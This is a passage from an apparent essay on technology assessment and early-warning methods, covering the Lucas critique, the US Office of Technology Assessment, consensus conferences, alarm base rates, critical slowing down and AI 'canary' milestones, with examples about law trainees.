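1. Governments estimate from past data how people respond to a change.
2. The people in those data were acting on the rules and expectations of their time.
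3. A new policy or a published forecast alters the rules or the expectations.
4. People who notice will behave differently.

It follows that an estimate may fail just when a government starts to rely on it.

The economist Robert Lucas brought this charge against the economic models of the 1970s, and economists call it the Lucas critique. Inflation is the standard example. Suppose that, in percentages:

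Unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation matches what people expect, but 5 per cent when they expect inflation of 2 per cent and get 4. An official looking at a run of such surprises might conclude that higher inflation lowers unemployment. But if the government holds inflation at 4 per cent every year, people come to expect it and unemployment returns to 6 per cent. In the United States, prices rose by about 5.5 per cent in 1969 and unemployment was 3.5 per cent. In 1975 prices rose by about 9 per cent, but unemployment was 8.5 per cent. The jump in oil prices between those years was partly responsible, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

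Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made a related point in 1975. The Bank had found a steady relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but it broke down once the Bank tried to use it. Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control. For example, if a ministry paid law firms for each trainee, firms could take on trainees and teach them very little. The ministry could then no longer use the number of trainees to predict how many experienced lawyers there would be.

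The fourth premise is the weakest. People change their behavior in response to a policy or forecast only if they notice it and have both a reason and a way to respond. Those changes can also be predictable. In a 1975 study of the American market for new lawyers, Richard Freeman found that high starting salaries drew students into law school. They graduated three years later into a crowded market, salaries fell, and fewer students applied. A ministry that knew this could expect a surplus of new lawyers a few years after salaries rose.

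A forecaster can even allow for reactions to the forecast itself, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose 20 per cent of law graduates would fail to find a post if the ministry published nothing, and each percentage point in its forecast puts off enough students to lower that rate by a quarter of a point:

Actual rate = 20 − 0.25 × forecast

If the ministry forecasts a rate of 20 per cent, the actual rate will be 15, but if it forecasts 16, the forecast will be correct. To find the correct forecast, the ministry has to know how strongly students react to forecasts, which it could learn only from experience. A bank run is even harder to predict, because a forecast that it will happen and a forecast that it won't can each come true if enough customers believe it.

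Another answer to Lucas is to model the choices behind the totals. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, Daniel McFadden's team studied how much time and cost mattered to commuters choosing between car and bus. From this the team predicted that 6.3 per cent of commuters would take the train. The official forecast was 15 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2 per cent. McFadden admitted that the accuracy was partly luck. The model also covered only how people would travel from the homes they already had, not where they would move once the trains were running.

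### What is within reach

The novelist H. G. Wells foresaw the growth of suburbs in his 1901 book *Anticipations*. He argued that a city's size depends on how fast its people can travel, and that faster transport would spread London's population over much of southern England. In the same book he wrongly dismissed submarines, writing that he could not imagine one doing anything except suffocating its crew. A government in 1901 had no good way to tell which prediction to believe. It could, however, have treated the argument about cities as a conditional claim (if travel gets faster, people will live farther out) and checked it as cars spread.

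Researchers can often predict how people will adapt if a given change occurs, even when they can't predict the timing or size of the effects. For law trainees, a ministry can estimate how many each kind of firm hires now, extend the trend by a year and trial a subsidy. It can't predict which trainees will lose out, and it would be unwise to name the year when firms will stop training. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts of advanced AI the way defence planners treat contingencies, by preparing for those that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on how likely they are.

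The ministry can also work out in advance what pattern each possible cause would produce in its figures, which will help it recognise a break that has already begun. A slump in property sales should reduce hiring mainly in firms that handle property, while AI should reduce it wherever trainees mostly draft routine documents.

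## Technology assessment and anticipatory governance

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely social effects, done to inform public decisions. Some governments have funded this work since the early 1970s. OTA, the congressional office behind the 1979 study of the car, was the first national body of its kind. Most later ones either copied it or tried to correct its faults.

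### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees considering a scientific programme often had to rely on advice from the scientists who had thought it up and would spend the money. Nine years later Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the act required OTA to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology and to establish cause and effect where possible.

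Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on OTA's board. Unlike most advisory bodies, OTA could require executive departments to supply any information it asked for, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* describes how a study began, and other accounts fill in the rest:

1. A committee chair asked for a study, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party.
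2. Staff checked whether OTA could answer the question and whether both parties cared about it.
3. The board decided whether to go ahead.
4. A project team recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, hired contractors and held workshops.
5. Outside experts reviewed the draft, but OTA alone was responsible for what it said.
6. The board reviewed the study before release. The published report set out options and their drawbacks, and recommended none of them.

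The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and Congress capped the agency's staff at 143 for its last decade. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops, according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*. In 23 years, OTA produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began badly. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members had their own aides working inside it. The next director, Russell Peterson, drew up OTA's own list of subjects to study, including technology's effects on employment. This was closer to early warning, but congressional committees wanted answers to their own questions. John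 Gibbons, who took over in 1979, kept the office out of party disputes, and the board stopped choosing staff and panels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) credits these changes with winning the trust of both parties.

### From a request to a law

The federal wiretap law of 1968 protected conversations that an eavesdropper could hear, but by the early 1980s people were also sending electronic mail, which cannot be heard. A House judiciary subcommittee and a Senate committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the problem. Its report, *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985), concluded that new technology had outstripped the law and that legal protection for electronic mail was weak, ambiguous or non-existent.

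The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), repeated that finding, and Congress passed the act the same month. But members had introduced the first versions of the bill on 19 September 1985, weeks before OTA published, and hearings on the subject went back to 1984. OTA gave lawmakers who already wanted to act an authoritative description of the gap when they needed one.

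The act let police obtain messages without a warrant once they had been on a provider's computer for more than 180 days. This seemed reasonable when storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail, but storage later became almost free and people kept years of private letters online. Congress had closed the gap that OTA described without allowing for how people would change their habits.

### Why Congress closed it

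Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small part of Congress's own budget. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, praised OTA's "good, solid professionals" but said that other agencies did the same work. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed moving most of the analysts to the Congressional Research Service at about two-thirds of the cost. The proposal failed, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

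Critics also complained that a full study by the Office of Technology Assessment could take 18 months or more, so some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Conservatives thought the office was biased, mainly because of its work on President Reagan's missile defence plan. Few members of Congress ever used the office, which the Federation of American Scientists considers the real cause of its closure.

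Low demand and the suspicion of bias probably had the same cause. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study, and Democrats had chaired every House committee for forty years. Most of the Republicans who took over in 1995 had therefore never been able to order one. Packard's charge of duplication looks weaker in hindsight, because the General Accounting Office, one of the agencies he named, did not publish a technology assessment until 2002.

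### What replaced it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team of 49 people in 2019 and planned for as many as 140. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments since then, including those still in progress. Eight have AI in the title, on subjects such as drug development and medical diagnosis, and one covers the environmental and human effects of generative AI. None of the 44 titles mentions employment or education.

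GAO may get to those subjects. In its plan for 2027 to 2032, it predicts that emerging technology will reshape jobs and promises more assessments (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). But the agency is shrinking, and even the increase it requested for 2027 would leave it with a tenth fewer staff than in 2024. A House bill in 2025 would have cut its budget by about half, and its head warned that this would mean curtailing the science and technology work (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

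Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA just by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final budget left the money out. In late October 2026, Democrat Mark Takano introduced the latest bill to revive the office, with Republican Jay Obernolte and three other Democrats. It would create a Congressional Office of Technology, partly staffed by scientists on leave from universities and industry for up to a year. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the bill specifies no funding and had about two months to pass before the session ended.

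The bill would also require answers within two weeks. This is an understandable response to the old complaint that OTA was slow, and quick answers may create the demand that OTA lacked. Two weeks is enough to explain what an AI agent is, but not to find out why law firms are hiring fewer trainees. In *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the Federation of American Scientists expects the office to do longer studies as well, which would require money and permanent staff.

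The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a more modest plan that would establish GAO's team in law and give it $13.4 million a year for ten years. The draft still needed sponsors in July. The team would be less independent than a new office, but it already exists, and GAO has survived several changes of majority in Congress.

### Parliaments, citizens and laboratories

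European parliaments took up technology assessment as the Americans were losing interest in it. France set up an office in 1983 in which members of parliament write the reports themselves. Britain's office, founded in 1989, is best known for briefings of a few pages. The German parliament contracts the work out to a research institute, and the Dutch Rathenau Institute chooses many of its own subjects and addresses the public as well as parliament. These offices cost less than the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did, and several have kept operating for decades after it closed.

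Denmark changed who does the assessing. In a consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology first held in 1987, the judges are ordinary citizens:

1. The board picks a subject that parliament will soon have to deal with and invites a random sample of people to apply.
2. It chooses about fifteen of them, with varied backgrounds and no professional stake in the matter.
3. Over two weekends they learn the basics, write the questions they want answered and help choose the experts.
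4. At a public hearing, the experts answer and the citizens cross-examine them.
5. The citizens write a report, in which the experts may correct only factual errors, and present it to politicians and the press.

Lay people often ask questions that a technical panel leaves out, such as who will be liable or whether anyone needs the product. But fifteen lay people cannot represent a country, and they can only judge the technology as it is when they meet.

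Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment to influence a technology while engineers are still designing it. In this method, which Johan Schot and Arie Rip described in 1997, the assessor identifies who is shaping the product and whom it will affect, writes scenarios of how they might react to one another, and brings them together to discuss the scenarios. For software that drafts contracts, the group might include the vendor, a law firm, some trainees and the profession's regulator. One scenario might show trainees who never draft anything and so never learn to spot the software's mistakes. The vendor could then add a setting that has trainees write a first draft before they see the software's.

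David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz (2002) moved technology assessment earlier still, into the research programme. Their real-time technology assessment has four parts. Researchers study how society responded to comparable technologies in the past, map who is funding and doing the new research, track what the public and the media think of it, and use these findings to discuss with the scientists what to do next. Constructive assessment relies mainly on bringing the parties together, whereas the real-time version adds continuous measurement, so that scientists can see opinion shifting while they can still adjust their research.

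Anticipatory governance grew out of this work. Guston and others developed it at Arizona State University, in a centre for the study of nanotechnology that the US National Science Foundation began funding in 2005. It has three parts:

- **Foresight** means writing several plausible futures and asking what each would demand of institutions, without betting on one.
- **Engagement** means involving the public before opinions harden. In 2008 the centre convened 74 people at six sites to discuss technologies for enhancing human abilities.
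- **Integration** means getting scientists to consider social effects in their daily decisions. Erik Fisher's project placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories, where they regularly asked researchers what they were deciding, what else they could do and whom it might affect.

| Method | Who assesses | When | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary assessment | Analysts and outside experts | When legislators ask, or the office sees a need | Briefings or policy options |
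| Consensus conference | About fifteen citizens | Before a political decision | A report to parliament and the press |
| Constructive assessment | Designers, users and critics together | During design | Changes to the product |
| Real-time assessment | Social scientists in a research programme | During research | Continuous feedback to scientists |
| Anticipatory governance | Scientists, social scientists and the public | Before products exist | Institutions readier to respond |

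In 2026, it is too late to assess AI before products exist. But firms and schools are still deciding how to organise work around the models, and constructive technology assessment is well suited to these decisions.

### What the record shows

Technology assessment has had documented effects on law and policy. After a 1987 Danish conference on gene technology, parliament barred the first national biotechnology programme from funding work on animals. After another conference in 1989, it rejected food irradiation, except for dried spices. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2010 that the conversations in laboratories had led to safer practices and some new research ideas.

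Most of this evidence comes from the people who ran the exercises, and it doesn't establish whether the exercises caused what followed. Danish politicians were already uneasy about gene technology in 1987, and American politicians were already drafting a privacy bill in 1985, so both may have acted anyway. Fisher's project compared paired laboratories, which most projects have not attempted, but changes in safety practice do not demonstrate changes in society.

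Accuracy has been studied even less. Nobody seems to have scored OTA's publications systematically, though it would not be hard to start. The car study projected 1.8 trillion miles of driving in 2000. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Americans drove passenger cars 1.6 trillion miles that year, so the projection was about 12 per cent too high. But they drove another 0.9 trillion miles in pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, many of which had replaced the family car. Makers promoted these vehicles partly because they faced looser fuel-economy rules. The projection was therefore nearly right about cars but a poor guide to how much oil households would burn.

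OTA's 1984 paper on missile defense, which angered conservatives, has held up better. In it, the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote that a near-perfect shield against missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and Gibbons refused after three outside reviewers supported it. The United States never built such a shield, but this wasn't a complete test of Carter's judgment, because the end of the Cold War reduced the effort to build one. Carter was also judging whether a machine would work, which is easier than judging how a society will adapt to one.

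OTA was weaker on adaptation. In a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Richard Sclove argued that OTA had failed to explain how one technology can set off a chain of social and technical changes, or how seemingly unrelated technologies can combine. The car study shows that OTA could sometimes explain such a chain. Still, Sclove's criticism matters because governments most need help with these higher-order effects.

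The neglect of evaluation is partly excusable. Assessors mostly describe what could happen under different policies, so there may be no single forecast to score, and a good warning can prevent what it warned of. Neither excuse applies to plain projections such as the one for mileage. An office could end each study with a few dated predictions and check them after five years, at very little cost.

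### Objections

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the ethics of nanotechnology for taking imaginary futures too seriously. In the kind of argument he objected to, a writer first says that society would face certain problems if people could one day connect their brains to computers. A few pages later, the writer drops the "if" and treats the problems as urgent. Nordmann thought that ethical concern is scarce, so attention to remote possibilities leaves less for present problems, such as the safety of workers who handle new materials.

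The warning that speculation about a technology can lose its "if" and be treated as fact is sound, and it applies to much writing about AI. The claim that concern is scarce can be tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Public concern therefore does not seem to be a fixed quantity. An assessment office does have a limited budget, however, so studying brain implants leaves it less time to study warehouse workers.

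Guston treats foresight as practice in responding to several possible futures, not as a prediction of which one will occur. This helps only if the exercise covers ordinary futures as well as dramatic ones. Forecasters also cannot always tell which developments are close, as those who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 found out.

Another objection is that whoever pays for an assessment decides its subject. Congressional requests and mandates take up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources, so it has little left to study a slow effect that no committee has noticed. The Arizona centre was part of a national programme whose main purpose was to promote nanotechnology, and critics of such centres suspect that their real purpose is to make the public comfortable with decisions already taken. A board with equal numbers from each party, as OTA had, helps prevent one party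 from capturing the office, but the office may still neglect subjects that both parties would rather avoid. OTA's refusal to withdraw Carter's paper is less reassuring than it looks, because the Pentagon wasn't paying for it. Letting an office spend a fixed share of its budget on subjects it chooses would help more, although Peterson's experience suggests that sponsors will resent it.

Governments can also ignore advice, or stop paying for it. The Danish Board of Technology, though widely admired in the field, lost its state funding after 2011 and had to continue as a private foundation. A legal duty to reply makes advice harder to ignore. Britain's government, for example, must respond each year to its independent climate advisers. It can still reject their advice, but it has to give its reasons in public.

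### The new AI assessments

Two international bodies now assess AI, and neither tells governments what to do. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and about 100 experts contribute. Representatives of some thirty countries and several international organisations comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them.

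The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The 2026 edition gives more space to misuse and malfunction than to wider social effects. Among those effects, it concentrates on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. It identifies serious gaps in the evidence. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and early studies of employment found little overall effect but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers. Policymakers can act on such evidence or wait for better, a choice the report calls an "evidence dilemma".

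The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with a broader remit. Its members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between bodies with separate leadership. The United Nations (2026) lists seven domains for the panel's preliminary report of July 2026, and most of them concern society in some way.

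The panel had only a few months to prepare the preliminary report, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027, with shorter thematic briefs. The panel warns that the evidence available to governments changes rapidly, often conflicts and may not reflect local conditions. A study of young programmers in California may reveal little about clerks in Nairobi, and a panel that relies on published research can't fill that gap by reviewing more of it.

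The UN panel has a global remit but can only request company records, whereas the board of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a national body, could subpoena them.

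## Early-warning signals: lead time, thresholds and false alarms

When Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment, it asked for early indications of technology's effects. Providing them requires warning signals, which are things an observer can measure now that indicate a harmful change is noticeably more likely later, while there is still time to respond. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and may draw on many signals or none. An incident report records a harm that has already occurred. A lagging indicator moves only after the change it reflects, as unemployment does when it keeps rising after a recession has ended.

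The same figure can be a lagging indicator of one change and an early warning of another. For example, a fall in the number of law trainees comes after firms have decided to give drafting to AI, but years before any shortage of experienced advocates.

The quality of a signal depends on three things:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of upheavals that an alarm preceded.
- **Specificity** is the share of quiet cases in which there was no alarm.
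- **Lead time** is the interval between the alarm and the change.

Detecting more real problems, or detecting them earlier, usually means more false alarms. A ministry that sounds the alarm at a smaller fall in trainee hiring will catch more real collapses, but it will also mistake more ordinary bad years for collapses. If it waits for another year's figures, it will make fewer mistakes but have a year less to act. The lead time needed depends on the response. Six months may be plenty of time to change a benefit rate, but it is little use to a law school with a three-year course.

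### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose upheavals occur in 2 per cent of cases each year, and a detector is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not one is coming. Among 1,000 cases, there will be 20 upheavals in a year, and the detector will give an alarm before 16 of them. It will also give a false alarm in 196 of the other 980 cases. Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or about 7.5 per cent, will be correct.

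With b for the base rate, which is the share of cases where an upheaval occurs, the general formula is:

Share of alarms that are true = (b × sensitivity) ÷ (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

The detector is still informative, because an alarm raises the chance of an upheaval from 2 to 7.5 per cent and the absence of one lowers it to 0.5 per cent. But an official who predicted an upheaval after every alarm would be wrong about twelve times out of thirteen.

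Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the detector caught all 20 upheavals and still gave 196 false alarms, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be true. For half of them to be true at the original sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 80 per cent to more than 98 per cent. Another option is to wait until a second, equally good detector also gives an alarm. If their errors were independent, about a quarter of the joint alarms would be true, but this approach would miss about 7 of the 20 upheavals. In practice, two detectors often use the same employment figures and so produce the same errors.

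### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. The table shows one imaginary detector at three settings, again for 1,000 cases with 20 upheavals. The cost of a miss is the loss that a timely response would have prevented.

| Setting | Sensitivity and specificity | Misses | False alarms | Best if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 20 | 0 | less than 5 times a false alarm |
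| Strict | 50% and 95% | 10 | 49 | 5 to 25 times |
| Middle | 80% and 80% | 4 | 196 | 25 to 98 times |
| Lenient | 95% and 50% | 1 | 490 | more than 98 times |

Moving from the strict to the middle setting prevents 6 misses and adds 147 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 147 ÷ 6, or about 25, times as harmful as a false alarm. The next step prevents only 3 more misses and adds 294 false alarms.

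A ministry can use several thresholds because its possible responses differ in cost. A small fall in hiring is reason enough to order an extra survey of law firms, since little is lost if the alarm is false. A wage subsidy costs far more, so it should require a larger fall or a survey that confirms the small one.

### Signals of an approaching tipping point

Some systems have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they shift abruptly to a different state. A clear lake that takes in fertiliser for years may look much the same until it suddenly turns green, so monitoring its colour would give little warning. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that the way a system recovers from small disturbances can give more warning.

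The simplest version is:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its usual level, and φ (phi) is the share of that distance left one period later. A disturbance shrinks by half in one period if φ is 0.5, in nearly seven periods if φ is 0.9, and in 69 if φ is 0.99. As a system nears a tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken and φ approaches 1. This is called critical slowing down.

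Slow recovery also makes the system's swings wider, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. If the noise has variance σ² and the system's own variance V is steady, then V = φ²V + σ², which gives:

V = σ² ÷ (1 − φ²)

The variance is 1.3σ² at φ = 0.5, 5.3σ² at φ = 0.9 and about 50σ² at φ = 0.99. An observer who can't disturb the system on purpose can therefore look for rising variance, or for rising autocorrelation, where each measurement more closely resembles the one before it.

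Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis in which autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a whole-lake experiment in which ecologists gradually added top predators to one lake over three years and monitored an unaltered neighbouring lake. Warning signals appeared in the lake with added predators more than a year before its food web finished changing.

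The method has known weaknesses. A sudden outside shock gives no signal because the system hasn't been slowing down beforehand. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation may take a long series of measurements. Variance can also rise only because the noise has grown. If a pandemic makes all hiring twice as erratic, σ doubles and the variance quadruples, even though φ is the same. Similar signals can precede a milder shift, so they don't prove that the coming change will be abrupt or hard to reverse.

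### Looking only at systems that collapsed

Researchers usually test these signals on systems they already know collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that this makes the signals look better than they are, because the chance of seeing a signal before a collapse is different from the chance that a collapse will follow a signal. The fallacy is named after cases like a Californian trial in which an expert put the chance that a random person would match the suspect's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent, even though several people in a city of millions might match.

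Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that recovers if its numbers stay above a certain level and dies out if they fall below it. They kept conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but it still died out by chance in 266 runs. Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to be rising than in the simulations as a whole.

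Chance alone can produce this pattern. A healthy population always tends to return to its usual size, so it can fall to the fatal level only through a quick series of chance losses, which looks like slow recovery in the data.

These populations did die out, but that does not make the warnings right. Most living populations with the same drift would recover, so anyone who saw it should have expected recovery. Boettiger and Hastings got better results by fitting a specific model of an approaching tipping point, which gave no false signals in the 266 runs. Experiments also avoid the bias, and the lake is a good example because the ecologists chose it before it changed.

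### Slowing down in markets

*Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) applied the method to people's adoption of electric cars, using daily figures for these cars' share of advert views on Auto Trader, a British car-selling website, between 2018 and July 2023. Interest jumped on five occasions, after two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, a fuel shortage and two rises in fuel prices. The jump in June 2022 took more than six times as long to subside as the one in November 2020. Autocorrelation and variance also rose significantly over the whole period, which suggests that the dominance of petrol cars was becoming less stable.

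This is encouraging but weak evidence. The announcement in November 2020 was a single piece of news, whereas drivers in June 2022 paid high prices every time they filled up, so interest may have lasted longer only because its cause did. When Boulton and colleagues divided the market by price, the signals mostly lost statistical significance. They also warn that a government could force a social change too quickly for any signal to appear first, for example with a sudden worldwide ban on petrol cars.

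Financial markets have far more data, but the results are mixed. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no critical slowing down before major stock market crashes, although prices did become more variable. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compared seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets and found that the signals differed between them. Traders also tend to destroy any reliable signal by trading on it, an effect related to Goodhart's law.

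Nobody has shown that critical slowing down gives reliable warning of how a society will change in response to a technology. It could still be worth measuring where daily figures exist, because it takes little computation. Annual figures for trainee hiring would be far too sparse.

### Three systems in use

Governments already pay for early warning of political upheaval, banking crises and famine. For most of the period after the Second World War, they relied on experts' judgement to foresee upheavals. The experts' failures led governments to try statistical models, according to USIP, an American institute that studies how to prevent conflict.

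The best-known model came from a CIA-funded task force. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) counted 141 episodes of civil war, genocide, democratic breakdown or state collapse between 1955 and 2003. That is 1.9 per cent of about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year). They had usable data from two years earlier for 117 episodes, and compared each with three stable countries in the same region and year. A model with only four variables distinguished the two groups with over 80 per cent accuracy. Regime type was the most powerful variable, and the others were infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state-led discrimination.

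At 80 per cent accuracy, 57 per cent of alarms would be correct in a sample with three stable countries for every unstable one. Across the world, where upheavals are much rarer, only about 7 per cent would be correct. A yearly list drawn from 160 countries would include about 34, two or three of which would suffer an upheaval two years later. A foreign ministry could use such a list to decide where to send more analysts, but not which embassies to evacuate.

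Goldstone and colleagues set the threshold so that the rates of missed crises and false alarms were equal. This prevents researchers from picking whichever threshold makes their model look best, but it does not account for the consequences of each kind of error.

The model's predictive power has also declined. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that it peaked in 1995–2004, the period the original study had used to check the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explain only part of the decline. The causes of instability had changed, which is discouraging for attempts to predict the effects of AI from past technologies.

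The credit-to-GDP gap is the most widely used signal of banking crises. Statisticians divide the debts of households and firms by national income and measure how far this ratio has risen above its long-run trend. The gap is useful because lending tends to grow unusually fast for several years before a crisis. Under the international rules known as Basel III, a gap of 2 percentage points is a guide for when regulators should start requiring banks to hold extra capital. The suggested extra amount rises with the gap, reaching 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Banks normally get up to a year to comply, so the signal has to come well over a year before the crisis.

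The Bank for International Settlements publishes the gap between each country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend. It chose warning thresholds that would have caught at least two-thirds of past crises with as few false alarms as possible, so it decided in advance how many misses to tolerate. But Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl (2011) found that estimates of the American gap changed greatly in hindsight, because the current trend becomes clear only when later data arrive. In 2016 China's gap reached about 30 points, three times the upper threshold, and no general banking crisis followed in the next few years. This may have been a false alarm, or the Chinese government's campaign to restrain lending may have worked.

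Famine warning depends less on statistics. The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network in 1985, after the famine in Ethiopia. Its analysts follow rainfall, crops, food prices and child malnutrition, and project how hungry each area will be months ahead. They understand the usual sequence fairly well: the rains fail, herders sell their animals, grain prices rise, and poor families run out of things to sell.

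Analysts declare a famine when at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished and 2 people in every 10,000 die each day. The declaration is a lagging indicator because it requires people to be dying already. For Somalia, the first warnings came in August 2010 and the declaration in July 2011. A later study estimated that the famine killed about 258,000 people, many of them before the declaration.

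In September 2022, experts projected famine in two Somali districts by the end of the year. Aid increased and no famine was declared. Counting this as a false alarm would penalise the system for a warning that probably saved lives.

### What new technology lacks

The three systems watch for events that people have defined fairly precisely, and records of the same few measurements go back decades. Upheavals and banking crises have also happened often enough for researchers to check which signals came before them. If a signal preceded 80 per cent of 117 upheavals, its true sensitivity is probably between about 73 and 87 per cent, but if it preceded four out of five, the true figure could be anywhere from about 28 to over 99 per cent.

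Only a handful of technologies have changed whole societies, and each did so differently. Researchers can get more cases by studying smaller units. American telephone companies replaced operators with automatic exchanges one city at a time, mostly between the 1920s and the 1970s. Each city is a separate case of young women losing a common first job, so researchers can check whether any changes in local hiring preceded the loss. However, these cases all involve one technology, and AI is reaching every city at once.

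As the famine system suggests, another way to make up for missing cases is to understand the steps that lead to the harm and watch the early ones. Researchers have proposed something similar for AI.

### Canaries for AI

Coal miners took canaries underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, use the word for early signs that AI is about to become capable of something transformative. Whoever uses their method first has to name the event they are worried about. The method then has three steps:

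1. **Ask experts for milestones.** Interviewers ask each expert about something the expert knows well. A machine learning researcher would describe the limits of today's methods, for example, and a psychologist would say which human abilities machines lack. Each missing ability becomes a milestone.
2. **Draw a causal graph.** The experts draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A would allow progress on B. They argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree.
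3. **Pick the canaries.** These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that progress has to pass through.

One of their examples is using AI to manipulate voters. The interviewers would start by asking people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. The campaigners might answer that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts on language and machine learning would then map the abilities that a more convincing bot needs. Sentiment analysis, software's ability to detect the feelings in a text, might be a canary, and regulators could monitor research on it.

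In another example, the event is AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about what was missing. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves, as an illustration, and found three canaries:

- forming abstract representations whose parts can be separated and reused
- storing knowledge flexibly enough to retrieve and revise it
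- reasoning about things that are not directly visible, such as other people's intentions

They favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because monitoring a few unimportant milestones does less harm than missing an important one. A low threshold is reasonable as long as an alarm leads only to more monitoring or a public debate. They also admit that a good map of the capabilities AI lacks could help developers build them.

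### How the milestones have aged

The appendix to the original paper lists 34 abilities that experts thought machine learning lacked. By late 2026, AI clearly has several of them, including grammar, reading comprehension, answering questions about pictures and finding mathematical proofs. Others, such as learning continuously from new data, are harder to judge, and one, "conscious perception," has no agreed test.

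The experts were therefore right about many of the abilities that were coming, but the canaries were less useful as warnings. Cremer and Whittlestone expected abstract representations to underpin both grammar and mathematics. Models now do both very well, so either they formed such representations or the predicted links were wrong. Researchers can't easily tell which, because they have no simple test for when a network acquires the ability to form them.

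The method also assumes some delay between one milestone and the next. Large language models learned grammar, sentiment analysis and conversation from much the same training, so little time passed between the early-warning milestone and convincing bots.

An earlier list had a similar problem. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three canaries for advanced AI: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Most people first encountered the last of these with ChatGPT. Governments noticed and held their first AI safety summit within a year. But ChatGPT was already a finished product and spread very quickly, so it gave almost no lead time before its own social effects.

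### From capabilities to social change

Cremer and Whittlestone's voter example starts from a social harm, but all the milestones they map are technical. A convincing bot could exist for years without swaying an election, perhaps because voters distrust messages from strangers. Their method doesn't require this restriction, since a causal graph can include what people do as well as what machines can do. For law trainees, part of one might run like this:

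1. AI drafts routine contracts reliably.
2. Insurers agree to cover firms that use the drafts.
3. Clients refuse to pay for hours that trainees spend on drafting.
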